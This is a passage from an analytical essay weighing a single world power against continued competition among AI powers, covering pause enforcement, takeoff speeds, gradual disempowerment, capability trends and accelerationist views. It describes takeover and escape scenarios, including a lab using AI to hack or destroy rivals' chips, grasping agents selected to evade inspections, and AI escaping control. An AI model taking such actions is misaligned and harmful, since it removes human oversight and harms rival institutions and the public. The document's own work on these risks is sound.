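Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers much more than a world dictatorship, so defenders of a singleton can reply that Caplan and Forethought are attacking the worst version. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a similar range of views among scholars of international relations. Some envision a formal world state, while others prefer something much looser. A loose body might enforce a few rules about AI and leave countries their own courts, police and constitutions. People could still move abroad, and a dictator's heirs could still see how other countries lived.

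But stopping selection may take more and more rules. Suppose a treaty limits how many AI agents each company can run. Companies would then compete by making each agent more ruthless, and the treaty's members would need a rule about that too. If they also restricted what agents may do, companies might compete by lobbying for exemptions. National regulators deal with this kind of evasion all the time without becoming tyrants, but a national regulator who goes too far can lose an election, lose in court or lose business to another country. A world regulator could not lose business to another country, and might not face elections or courts either.

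A democratic world body would address some of these problems if it stayed democratic, but not a worry that Carlsmith raises in his essays on control and AI, which applies to well-meaning rulers as well as wicked ones. People with different values agree about most ordinary cases, such as whether to steal from the poor. But if someone with unlimited power reshapes everything to fit one set of values, small differences can become enormous. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would give money to a hospital, but with total control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

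Carlsmith doubts that most people's values are that far apart, and thinks many people would do far better as dictator than a paperclip maximiser would. He still finds any agent frightening in that role, and notes that human societies rely partly on nobody getting the chance to fill it. He also thinks that avoiding a dictator is not enough. A world divided among AI systems that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips would have a balance of power but nothing that people would value. Agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, which is much less than they would need to rule everything.

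### Decay without rivals

Hanson argues that rivalry is valuable because complex systems such as software, companies and empires tend to rot as they age, and newer competitors usually replace them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. Carlsmith also takes this concern seriously, and compares a badly run singleton to the guilds and monopolies that kept out newcomers and did the work worse.

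Hanson adds that a whole society can persuade itself to adopt a disastrous policy, much as a person can go through a dangerous mood. If there are many independent societies, some will avoid the mistake and carry on, but under a single world power no other society would be left to do so.

How far this favours rivalry depends on whether a government's mistakes harm only its own country. Suppose every government independently has a 1% chance of making a ruinous mistake in a given century. If each mistake ruins only the country that makes it, the chance that ten governments all ruin themselves is practically zero, against 1% for a single world government. But if any one mistake ruins everybody, as the release of a deadly self-copying agent might, the risk with ten governments is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. Hanson's argument therefore works well for schools, taxes and family life, where one country's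 mistakes mostly hurt that country, but badly for the technologies that make people want a singleton.

Bostrom answers the fear of stagnation by arguing that a singleton can permit a great deal of experiment inside its borders. Provinces could try different laws, and companies could compete on everything the basic rules left open. But a badly run country with strong rivals loses people and trade whether or not its rulers admit the problem, while a badly run province in a singleton continues until the centre decides to reform it. The centre may not want to copy a successful province that makes it look incompetent. Bostrom's reply is strongest where the centre lets people move freely between provinces, because residents can then show which experiments work by where they choose to live, without waiting for approval.

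A long-lived singleton might also meet a rival alien civilisation. Someone at Carlsmith's July 2025 talk asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained its own growth met aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilisation would probably lose or get caught in an arms race, but he guesses that intelligent life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that competition could return each time two civilisations met, but leaves the problem aside.

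### Competition inside a single power

Inside a single world power, ministries would still compete for budgets, factions for offices and AI agents for tasks. If the government lets those best at gaining power win, it will reproduce the selection for power that it was supposed to end. Carlsmith thinks preventing this would take intense foresight and control, which reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The rulers would have to anticipate conflicts within the government and shocks from outside, and notice changes in their own values, while still leaving room for people to learn and grow.

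Imperfect control can be enough, however. In the 48-round example, the ratio of grasping to careful agents grows by a factor of about 3.1 every 12 rounds. If a singleton inspects every agent once every 12 rounds and removes more than about 68% of the grasping ones each time, their share falls. A government that can act everywhere has long gaps between inspections to find the agents it missed.

Inspection selects for agents that are harder to catch. If inspectors catch one kind of grasping agent four times in five and another kind only half the time, the first kind dies out and the second grows by more than half from one inspection to the next. Inspectors are selected too. If the government promotes those who report the fewest problems, lenient inspectors will rise to the top, and the removal rate could fall below 68% without anyone intending it.

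Bostrom would manage this with taxes, subsidies and a power to step in later. Carlsmith mainly doubts the power to step in, which is useful only if its holders recognise a threat and still want to stop it. MacAskill suggests checking each generation of AI enforcers against a stored original. This would help keep them willing to stop threats, but it would help less with recognising them, because an enforcer that keeps its original goals perfectly may also keep its original blind spots.

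A singleton would also have to succeed for a very long time. If it had a constant 1% chance per century of losing control of its parts, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. If it learned from experience and halved the risk each century, its total chance of failure would never exceed 2%. Whether a singleton can police itself indefinitely therefore depends less on how good it is at the start than on whether it keeps improving, and Hanson expects a power without rivals to stop improving. If a singleton failed, the world might just return to competition and be no worse off than if it had never tried. It would be worse off if the singleton became a stable tyranny.

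### How planning to take control affects the race

Some of the harm may come before anyone gains sole power. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Critch (2022) considers a lab that plans to shut down every other AI project by force once it has a powerful and safe AI. The lab might hack rivals' computers, destroy their chips with tiny robots, or make threats. Critch accepts that a careless later project could cause human extinction even if the first one is safe, but thinks the plan would do damage while the lab was still carrying it out.

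The lab would have to hire people who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would avoid working with it, and its staff would start to distrust colleagues who had doubts. If it did gain a powerful AI, the staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Rival labs would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and hurry to build a powerful AI first. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the lab's chief executive should worry too, since employees willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day violate their employer's.

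The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and a team would strongly mind losing to a rival that plans to shut it down. Announcing such a plan would make the other developers more reckless, but the case for a decisive lead treats their recklessness as fixed.

Critch objects to AI companies holding the power to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but not to humanity holding it. He argues that a company that develops surprising abilities can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and that those outsiders can help regulate everyone. Several commenters thought this too hopeful. One wrote that telling people the job belongs to the United Nations does not help someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Another, replying to Critch on the sequel,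 likened his objection to the ban American regulators placed on early COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the disease. That commenter expected cautious projects to be slower already and feared that extra obstacles would leave them less time to work safely.

Events in 2026 support each side a little. OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-ins brought governments and rivals into talks, as Critch's argument predicts. But the resulting White House accord was voluntary and would not stop a reckless project.

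### The power a pause needs

Critch wanted many institutions to achieve together what a single lab would otherwise do by force. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an immune system for the internet, in which states and companies would each install some of the devices that disable computers running rogue AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He said that plans sound less frightening when they are vague. Other commenters asked what would happen if the system wrongly identified a rogue AI in Russia or China, and argued that any monitor complex enough to recognise rogue AI could be hacked.

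These questions apply equally to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky now supports and to any pause that governments enforce on everybody. A pause that nobody can break is a singleton for one subject, like the grocers' contract to close on Sundays. Somebody has to inspect data centres, decide which projects are exempt and punish countries that cheat. If the enforcers let one laboratory continue for safety research, the people who control it gain exclusive access to frontier AI and official protection from competitors. Pause advocates who fear AI-enabled coups should therefore care as much about who runs the exempt projects as about how many chips the limit allows.

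A coalition enforcing a pause would differ from a single world power in several ways, all of which favor the pause. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the coalition together, so each could expose the other's abuses. Countries would keep their own governments, so any dictator would still face the succession problem Caplan describes. The enforcers would not need superhuman AI, and they would monitor clusters of more than 16 advanced chips, which hardly any private citizen owns. Max Hodak's prediction that a ban would need an exhaustive surveillance state looks exaggerated for a pause that starts now and lasts a few years.

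The worry looks less exaggerated for a long pause. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, a rule that has to cover clusters of 16 chips today would have to cover clusters of about five next year, two the year after and single chips the year after that. Inspectors would then be checking small offices and homes. Governments could prevent this by restricting research too, but then they would be policing what scientists study and publish. Either way, the enforcers would need more power the longer the pause lasted, and a decades-long ban on research would test Hanson's fears about stagnation.

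How long a pause must last depends on the reason for it. A pause meant to prevent loss of control over AI could in principle end, along with its inspections, once a condition such as reliable alignment methods is met. If the worry is selection, something must replace the pause, because competition would resume when it ended. National laws on what companies may do with their agents would not require a world power, but foreign competitors could undercut the countries that adopt them. A permanent global limit on copying agents would require enforcers with authority in every country for as long as people want the limit to hold.

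## Gradual or sudden progress, and one AI power or many

A permanent limit on copying AI agents is worth enforcing only if many powers are still competing once AI has far surpassed human abilities. If one power has already won by then, it can restrain its own agents without a treaty. How fast AI improves before that point partly determines which of these happens.

### Measuring a takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Measuring a takeoff's length requires a starting date, which is hard to fix. For example, a model might beat most programmers but be worse than most people at running a meeting, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as roughly human ability.

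In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. I will call such a takeoff gradual and any other takeoff sudden. At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which is faster than China grew at the height of its boom.

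A gradual takeoff can still be alarming. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays the same while AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
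| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth would take it past double. The takeoff therefore counts as gradual, even though AI output goes from 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would happen as AI output went from about 13% to 125% of human output. AI would have added almost no growth in the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as sudden.

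*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, whose slope is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski. It reviews a report by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build AI that is nearly as good as the decisive kind, and that AI to transform the economy before the decisive kind arrives. A common objection is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build cities. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

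The test might not give enough warning, because the most important events might not show up in economic statistics until it is too late. A laboratory could lose control of an AI, or one country could disable another's data centres, while the economy is still growing at 3% a year.

### Speed and the number of powers

How fast AI improves and how many powers survive are separate matters, since either gradual or sudden progress could leave one power or many. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies possible AI disasters, also lists the number of agents involved separately from the way a disaster unfolds.

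| | Several powers remain | One power remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Over 15 years, companies in every country give their agents more authority because their rivals have done so | A coalition with most of the world's AI chips grows a little faster than everyone else each year, until no outsider can resist it |
| Sudden | A far better training method leaks within days, and a dozen data centres in four countries are running superhuman AI a month later | One laboratory's AI redesigns itself over a few days and shuts down every other AI project |

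Gradual progress usually results in several competing powers, because rivals have time to copy the leader, hire its staff or steal its work. But even a small lead can become decisive if research speeds up enormously. The 2025 classification treats gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents.

A sudden takeoff with several powers is probably the worst case for anyone worried about selection, because the powers keep competing, each round of competition is extremely short, and nobody has time to write rules for it.

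### Why researchers want it slow, and what that costs

Many safety researchers hope for a gradual takeoff because it lets people correct their mistakes. After the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI was able to pause some training and tighten its monitoring. If its agents had been far more capable than people, it might never have had the chance. Millidge similarly argues that if a single AI took a decisive lead through rapid self-improvement, its makers would have to align it perfectly on the first attempt. A world of several AI powers gives people feedback and a chance to improve their methods, but Millidge accepts that competition among them could erode what people value.

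Someone who fears both loss of control and long-run selection faces a trade-off. Slow progress helps prevent loss of control, but it also tends to produce the conditions for selection. A sudden takeoff might end the competition, but it would remove nearly all the chances to correct an error.

Gradual progress also makes alignment harder in one way. In a sudden takeoff, a safe AI has to be capable enough to stop people from building dangerous ones, and people are its strongest opponents. In a gradual takeoff, it has to compete with other advanced AI systems already in use, some of which may not be aligned, so its developers have to make it more capable without making it less safe.

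### How slow change could go wrong by itself

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument that gradual progress is not safe by itself. It assumes no sudden jump in ability and no AI that conspires against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these systems cannot run without people. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so businesses need people both to make things and to buy them. A government needs people to pay its taxes and staff its police, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology has to keep enough believers alive to spread it.

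Next, competition leads companies and governments to hand work to AI, as in the freight example. Each replacement makes people a little less necessary.

As people become less necessary to economic, political and cultural systems, those systems have less reason to serve them. If wages shrink, businesses earn more by selling to other businesses than to households. A government funded by taxes from AI companies resembles one funded by oil revenue, and such governments tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Machines in an automated police force would not refuse orders out of sympathy. Ideas could spread from one AI to another without any human believing them. A small early case was Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and unrelated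 models could adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting.

Some of these systems already reward things that hurt people, and AI would collect those rewards more efficiently. Social media companies, for example, profit from holding people's attention, and AI could find better ways to hold it.

In the remaining steps, trouble in one system spreads to the others. Suppose the freight companies replace their drivers as well as their reviewers, and the government taxes the companies to pay the drivers a good income. The drivers are no poorer, but they can no longer strike, and the government relies on the companies for revenue. If the drivers campaign to bring back human reviewers, the companies can threaten to move abroad, which would end the tax that funds the drivers' income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state has solved an economic problem by making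 itself less independent.

They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to survive.

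This supports Dafoe's worry that competition will stop rewarding good treatment of people once AI replaces their labour. It also weakens the best reply to the freight example, since the laws that limit competition exist partly because workers could stop working and soldiers could stop obeying. If AI removes that leverage, the laws may weaken while competition intensifies.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

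*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the danger at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned AI might do better. It also predicts that people will deal with the problems as they emerge.

A reader of *Gradual disempowerment*, the online post that introduced the argument, couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to stop building gold statues of AI gods while voters starved. This objection is strong against the worse ending but weaker against the milder one, in which nobody is starving and the drivers have a comfortable income, because a politician would have nothing so obvious to campaign against.

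Many critics rely on AI itself to solve the problem. If everyone has an honest and capable AI adviser, it can warn them that they are losing influence and help them organise. One of the researchers behind the argument replied under a post by Mowshowitz that the outcome depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to stop. Or they might compete to make the most frightening binding threats, while the weaker states refused a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. He said he was not certain which way it would go. Nobody has tested with real governments whether AI advisers make cooperation easier, and this is probably the most important thing to find out about a gradual path.

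The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest, conflict and political movements, so society slides towards disaster without anyone resisting. He adds that people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of overwhelming AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives. On this view, slow technological progress may still lead to sudden social change, in either direction.

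The events of 2026 partly support him, since employees petitioned, companies paused and the White House summoned executives. But most of this followed break-ins that made headlines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are describing changes that go unreported, such as a company no longer paying someone to read its contracts.

The number of remaining powers may matter as much as how quickly they change. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI responded with a model in which, if there are only two states, both can keep treating their citizens well. The organiser who wrote the summary still thought afterwards that the best available plan was to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

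### Which path is unfolding

Nobody can apply Christiano's test yet, because world output has not doubled within four years, let alone one. Researchers have to look at AI's abilities instead. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, it would take a little under two years for time horizons to reach tasks that take a person a working year.

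A trend with a constant doubling time grows fast but predictably. In a sudden takeoff, the doubling time would probably keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months. Limits on chips and electricity would stop the process long before that, but people living through it would still experience the progress as sudden.

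The doubling time has fallen somewhat. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put it at about 6.5 months over the whole record and 4.3 months for models since 2023. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

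Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of them. The best fit was a pair of straight lines. Ability jumped when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then improved two to three times faster than before. This looks more like a one-off increase in the rate of progress than a runaway process, although several accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well.

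The strongest evidence for more sudden progress comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) says METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR this year, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By March, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

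Evidence from everyday work points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He reconstructed the public trend's implied horizon for September as 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure was also growing much more slowly than the public trend. Real tasks are vaguer than test tasks, and employees may ask for things that nobody could do, so the public and internal figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a developer has to do vague tasks as well as well-defined ones to improve its models.

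METR's newer tests found a similar gap. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR now rates the best models' work on this task "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

AI progress is currently fast but gradual, and it is spread across at least five American companies and several Chinese ones. If AI's weak judgement is what holds research back, and that judgement is improving as fast as it seems to be, progress could speed up within a year or two. Even at the current pace, models' time horizons grow tenfold in the year a legislature might take to pass a liability law.

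### A comparison with invented numbers

The choice between the two paths depends on how three dangers trade off. All the probabilities here are made up.

| Assumption | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control | 10% | 30% |
| Several powers remain, if it does not | 80% | 10% |
| Competition destroys most value, if several remain | 40% | 40% |
| The single power governs terribly, if only one remains | 30% | 30% |

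If each of the three disasters counts as a total loss, the chance of a good outcome on the gradual path is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 56%. On the sudden path it is 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7), or about 48%. The most likely disaster on the gradual path is value erosion, at 29%. On the sudden path it is loss of control, at 30%, followed by a bad singleton, at 19%.

With everything else unchanged, the sudden path is better when the chance that competition causes value erosion is above about 52%. This threshold is lower for someone who trusts a single power more. It is 38% if the chance that the single power governs terribly is 10%, and 65% if that chance is 50%.

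The risk of losing control matters just as much. If a sudden takeoff carried a 19% chance of it instead of 30%, the two paths would come out equal even with the original 40% erosion risk. If both paths carried the same risk of losing control, the only question would be whether competition or a single ruler is more likely to end badly. People who are confident about alignment and afraid of selection should therefore lean towards speed, while those who are worried about alignment should lean against it even if they accept most of the selection argument.

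Treating value erosion as a total loss favours the sudden path. If an eroded future were half as good as a good one, the gradual path would be slightly better even if erosion were certain whenever several powers remained. The numbers also don't account for who would win a sudden takeoff. If the winner were whoever skimped most on safety, the 30% risk of terrible government would be too low.

### Trying to get both

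The obvious compromise is to keep progress gradual and use the time to agree on limits before competition does much damage. Suppose someone puts the risk of value erosion at 60%, high enough to prefer the sudden path by 47% to 41%. A 14% chance of reaching an agreement that fully prevented erosion would be enough to reverse this preference. So someone would have to be very pessimistic about both competition and diplomacy to prefer a sudden takeoff on these grounds.

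Kulveit and colleagues suggest that under such agreements, governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue AI generates to pay for human participation in key industries. People could also have AI delegates that argue for their interests at the speed of the rest of the system. But each restriction reduces profit, and larger reductions create a greater reward for evasion. A country that adopts the rules alone would fall behind, like the one that taxed its grasping agents. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think their success depends on international coordination.

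Such agreements are easier to reach while several powers are roughly level. Each can imagine losing, so a rule that protects losers appeals to all of them. Once one pulls ahead, it has less reason to sign. This favours settling the terms early and revising them later, even if nobody knows at first exactly what the agents will be able to do.

The other compromise is for a coalition to build a lead and then go slowly. This would keep the chance to correct mistakes and give the coalition the power to restrain competition. If the coalition lowered the risk of losing control to 10% and still had a 30% chance of governing terribly, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, better than either path in the table. If the risk of terrible government rose above 38%, the gradual path would be better.

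The coalition also has to hold together while it goes slowly. If it broke up, its members would probably race one another using everything they had learned, and the result might be no better than the sudden path's 48%. On these numbers, the plan beats ordinary gradual progress only if the coalition has at least a 51% chance of lasting until the work is finished. Chips that pile up during a deliberate slowdown make a break-up more dangerous, because any member that leaves can use them all at once.

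## The case for speed without a single winner

A coalition that plans to build a lead and then go slowly needs everyone else to trust that it will win cleanly and then restrain itself. Many people who want AI to advance quickly trust nobody that far. They oppose a pause because somebody would have to enforce it, and they oppose consolidation because it would let one actor decide for everyone. They would rather let competition continue. Some think whatever it produces is worth having. Others expect it to reward decent behaviour, or want to build defences that make losing less dangerous.

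### Growth as a natural process

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, developed in 2022 in online posts such as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

The *Notes* start from the biophysicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well, which might help explain why life arose. They extend the idea to economies, arguing that civilisations grow when they find more energy and use it more cleverly, so the universe favours larger and smarter ones, and people should help the process along. In this account, markets are how a civilisation discovers better uses of energy. The *Notes* add that intelligence may have to leave human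 bodies to reach the stars, and they declare no particular loyalty to biology.

Supporters of e/acc accept much of what people who fear selection predict, but see no reason to mourn it. They oppose a pause because it would slow the search for better technology, and a singleton because it would end that search. The objection to a singleton doesn't depend on physics. Nobody knows in advance which companies, laws and machines will work, and competition tries many at once.

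There is some evidence that growth follows a course nobody chose. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that Germany and Japan were back on their pre-war growth paths less than a decade after the Second World War, and that the density of transistors on chips has risen at a remarkably predictable rate. In his view technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Social constructivist historians object that close study of any particular invention shows people making choices, and that calling the result inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to choose differently. Dafoe thinks people who want to change history need to know where they will meet resistance. That is a reason to choose carefully where to intervene, but it doesn't support accelerating whatever is already under way.

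The British philosopher Nick Land, whom many accelerationists regard as a forerunner, makes a harsher version of the argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *Against Orthogonality*, Land replied that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that pursues anything else, so the only goal that lasts is the growth of intelligence. He acknowledged that this process is unkind, writing in *Hell-Baked* that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that ruthless selection produced every ability people are proud of.

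Land's prediction assumes that agents with other goals must spend resources on those goals now. Shulman's patient colonists, who expand first and create happy people later, would lose almost nothing to a pure expander unless redesigning themselves safely took a lot of resources. Even if Land is right about who wins, it doesn't follow that the winner is worth having, since selection produced malaria as well as eyes and maternal affection.

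The argument from physics has the same gap. A wildfire dissipates energy very well, and so do the star-burning colonists in Hanson's 1998 model. The *Notes* speak of carrying the light of consciousness to the stars, yet Bostrom's society of outsourced modules, in which nobody is conscious, could capture more energy than one full of people. The appeal to nature also faces a dilemma, because an irresistible tendency towards growth needs no movement to promote it, and if people can resist the tendency, they need a reason not to.

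One commenter on Millidge's December 2025 talk objected that "there just is no natural force that systematically produces goodness". What competition produces depends on what is rewarded. In simulated markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection made agents far more accurate under one payment rule and far less accurate under another, so an accelerationist who favors the first result has to care who sets the payment rule.

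### Hanson on descendants who differ from us

Hanson defends competition without appealing to nature. He argues that people who fear AI favor their own kind in a way they would not defend in other cases.

People in 1600 would have disliked much of what people believe today, but few of us wish they had been able to prevent it. Our descendants will probably diverge from us just as far even if all of them are human. AIs will come out of our civilisation and learn from what we have written, so Hanson thinks we should see them as descendants too, and accept them as parents accept children who turn out differently. In his 2023 post *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, he suggested that much of the alarm about AI is really alarm about rapid change. Preventing such change would require controlling what all future people and machines value, and he fears a government that could do this more than he fears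 the change.

If each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values, about 12% of the original values remain after 20 generations. That takes 500 years if a generation lasts 25 years, and 20 years if a new generation of AI arrives annually. Hanson sees these as the same change at two speeds. But he passes over one advantage of the slower change, which gives each generation time to argue with the next and sometimes persuade it.

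Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* shows how much competition he is willing to accept. It describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Anyone can copy a good worker, so wages fall close to the cost of running the hardware. Most ems are copies of a small number of very productive people, and they work most of the time. Hanson and Bostrom disagree more about how bad this would be than about what would happen. Bostrom regards a Malthusian world much like this one as a disaster, while Hanson expects most ems to find their lives worth living and ordinary humans to live on their investments.

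Carlsmith finds some of Hanson's critique implausible, but he thinks it identifies a real discomfort. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, and that losing a single ingredient could make the future worthless. For example, an AI that lacked only our sense of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith says several of his friends would be happy with that future. If small differences in values are fatal, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximiser, and most people are equally dangerous to one another. Someone who followed this reasoning to its end could trust only their present self, since a book they read next week might change their mind.

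He doesn't accept that conclusion, but he also refuses to assume that all humans would agree if they thought for long enough. He calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough to agree.

The fragility argument applies only if an agent has unchecked power and pushes its values to their extreme. When many parties must share the world, none of them can do that. This supports Hanson's preference for many powers over one, but gives less support to his tolerance of whatever those powers come to want. If human descendants might also drift toward terrible values, that is a reason to worry about them too, and Assadi's idea of an evolutionary future already covers both cases. People today also have far more influence over the first generations of AI than over their own great-great-grandchildren.

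### Cooperation as a way of winning

Hanson asks people to accept descendants unlike themselves. Millidge thinks those descendants might be less alien, because the competition that made people friendly and fair could do the same for AIs.

Millidge explains particular feelings by the jobs they do. Affection secures allies who will help in bad times, curiosity makes an animal explore, and anger leads it to punish cheats. Envy makes a group harder for one member to dominate, because the others resent anyone who grows too powerful. He treats duty and justice as rules of thumb built on these drives. People can't calculate every time whether a theft would benefit them, so societies teach that stealing is wrong. He considers it an advantage for alignment that language models learn from the writing in which people passed on these rules.

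He names six conditions under which such values evolve, and doubts that AIs will meet them all.

| Condition | What it does | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Lets a coalition punish any one member | One agent becomes stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Makes cooperation worth the effort | Agents obsessed with a single goal have little to exchange |
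| A need to guard against cheating | Gives honesty and trust their purpose | AIs read one another's internal states, so nobody can cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Makes betrayal costly later | Agents merge, so it becomes unclear who did what |
| Good communication | Allows bargains and alliances | Probably nothing, since AIs could communicate better than people |
| Limited powers of calculation | Makes fixed moral rules useful | An AI works out each time whether betrayal would pay |

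Some of these failures would be harmless or even welcome. A world where cheating was impossible would need less honesty. AIs might also cooperate far better than people, because they could share thoughts directly and remember every past betrayal.

But this may undermine the balance of power that the argument needs. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize power and tax collectors who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send copies of itself. Millidge expects minds to merge into much larger ones, as single cells once formed animals, and concedes that the result may still be a singleton. He hopes that a mind formed this way would have broadly attractive values because it would have to persuade others to join, but it would have to do so only while joining is voluntary.

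Cooperation among equals may also exclude the weak. Suppose three AI powers hold 40%, 30% and 25% of the world's resources, humans hold the remaining 5%, and any coalition with more than half can get its way. Any two AI powers then have a majority, and adding the humans never turns a losing side into a winning one, so nobody has a reason to offer them anything. If the AI powers instead hold 40%, 30% and 20% and humans hold 10%, the two smaller AI powers together have exactly half and need the humans to outvote the largest, which gives humans a little bargaining power. One commenter on the talk pointed to how people, who cooperate with one another, have treated other animals.

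Another commenter questioned whether the resulting behaviour would count as friendship. The commenter argued that people have friends because they care about them, but drop a merely useful habit, such as using a particular appointment calendar, as soon as a better one appears. An AI that cooperated out of habit would stop once cooperation was no longer useful to it. Millidge mostly accepted the criticism. He answered that competition produced goodness in our case but doesn't always, and that a stable system of cooperation might leave humans out.

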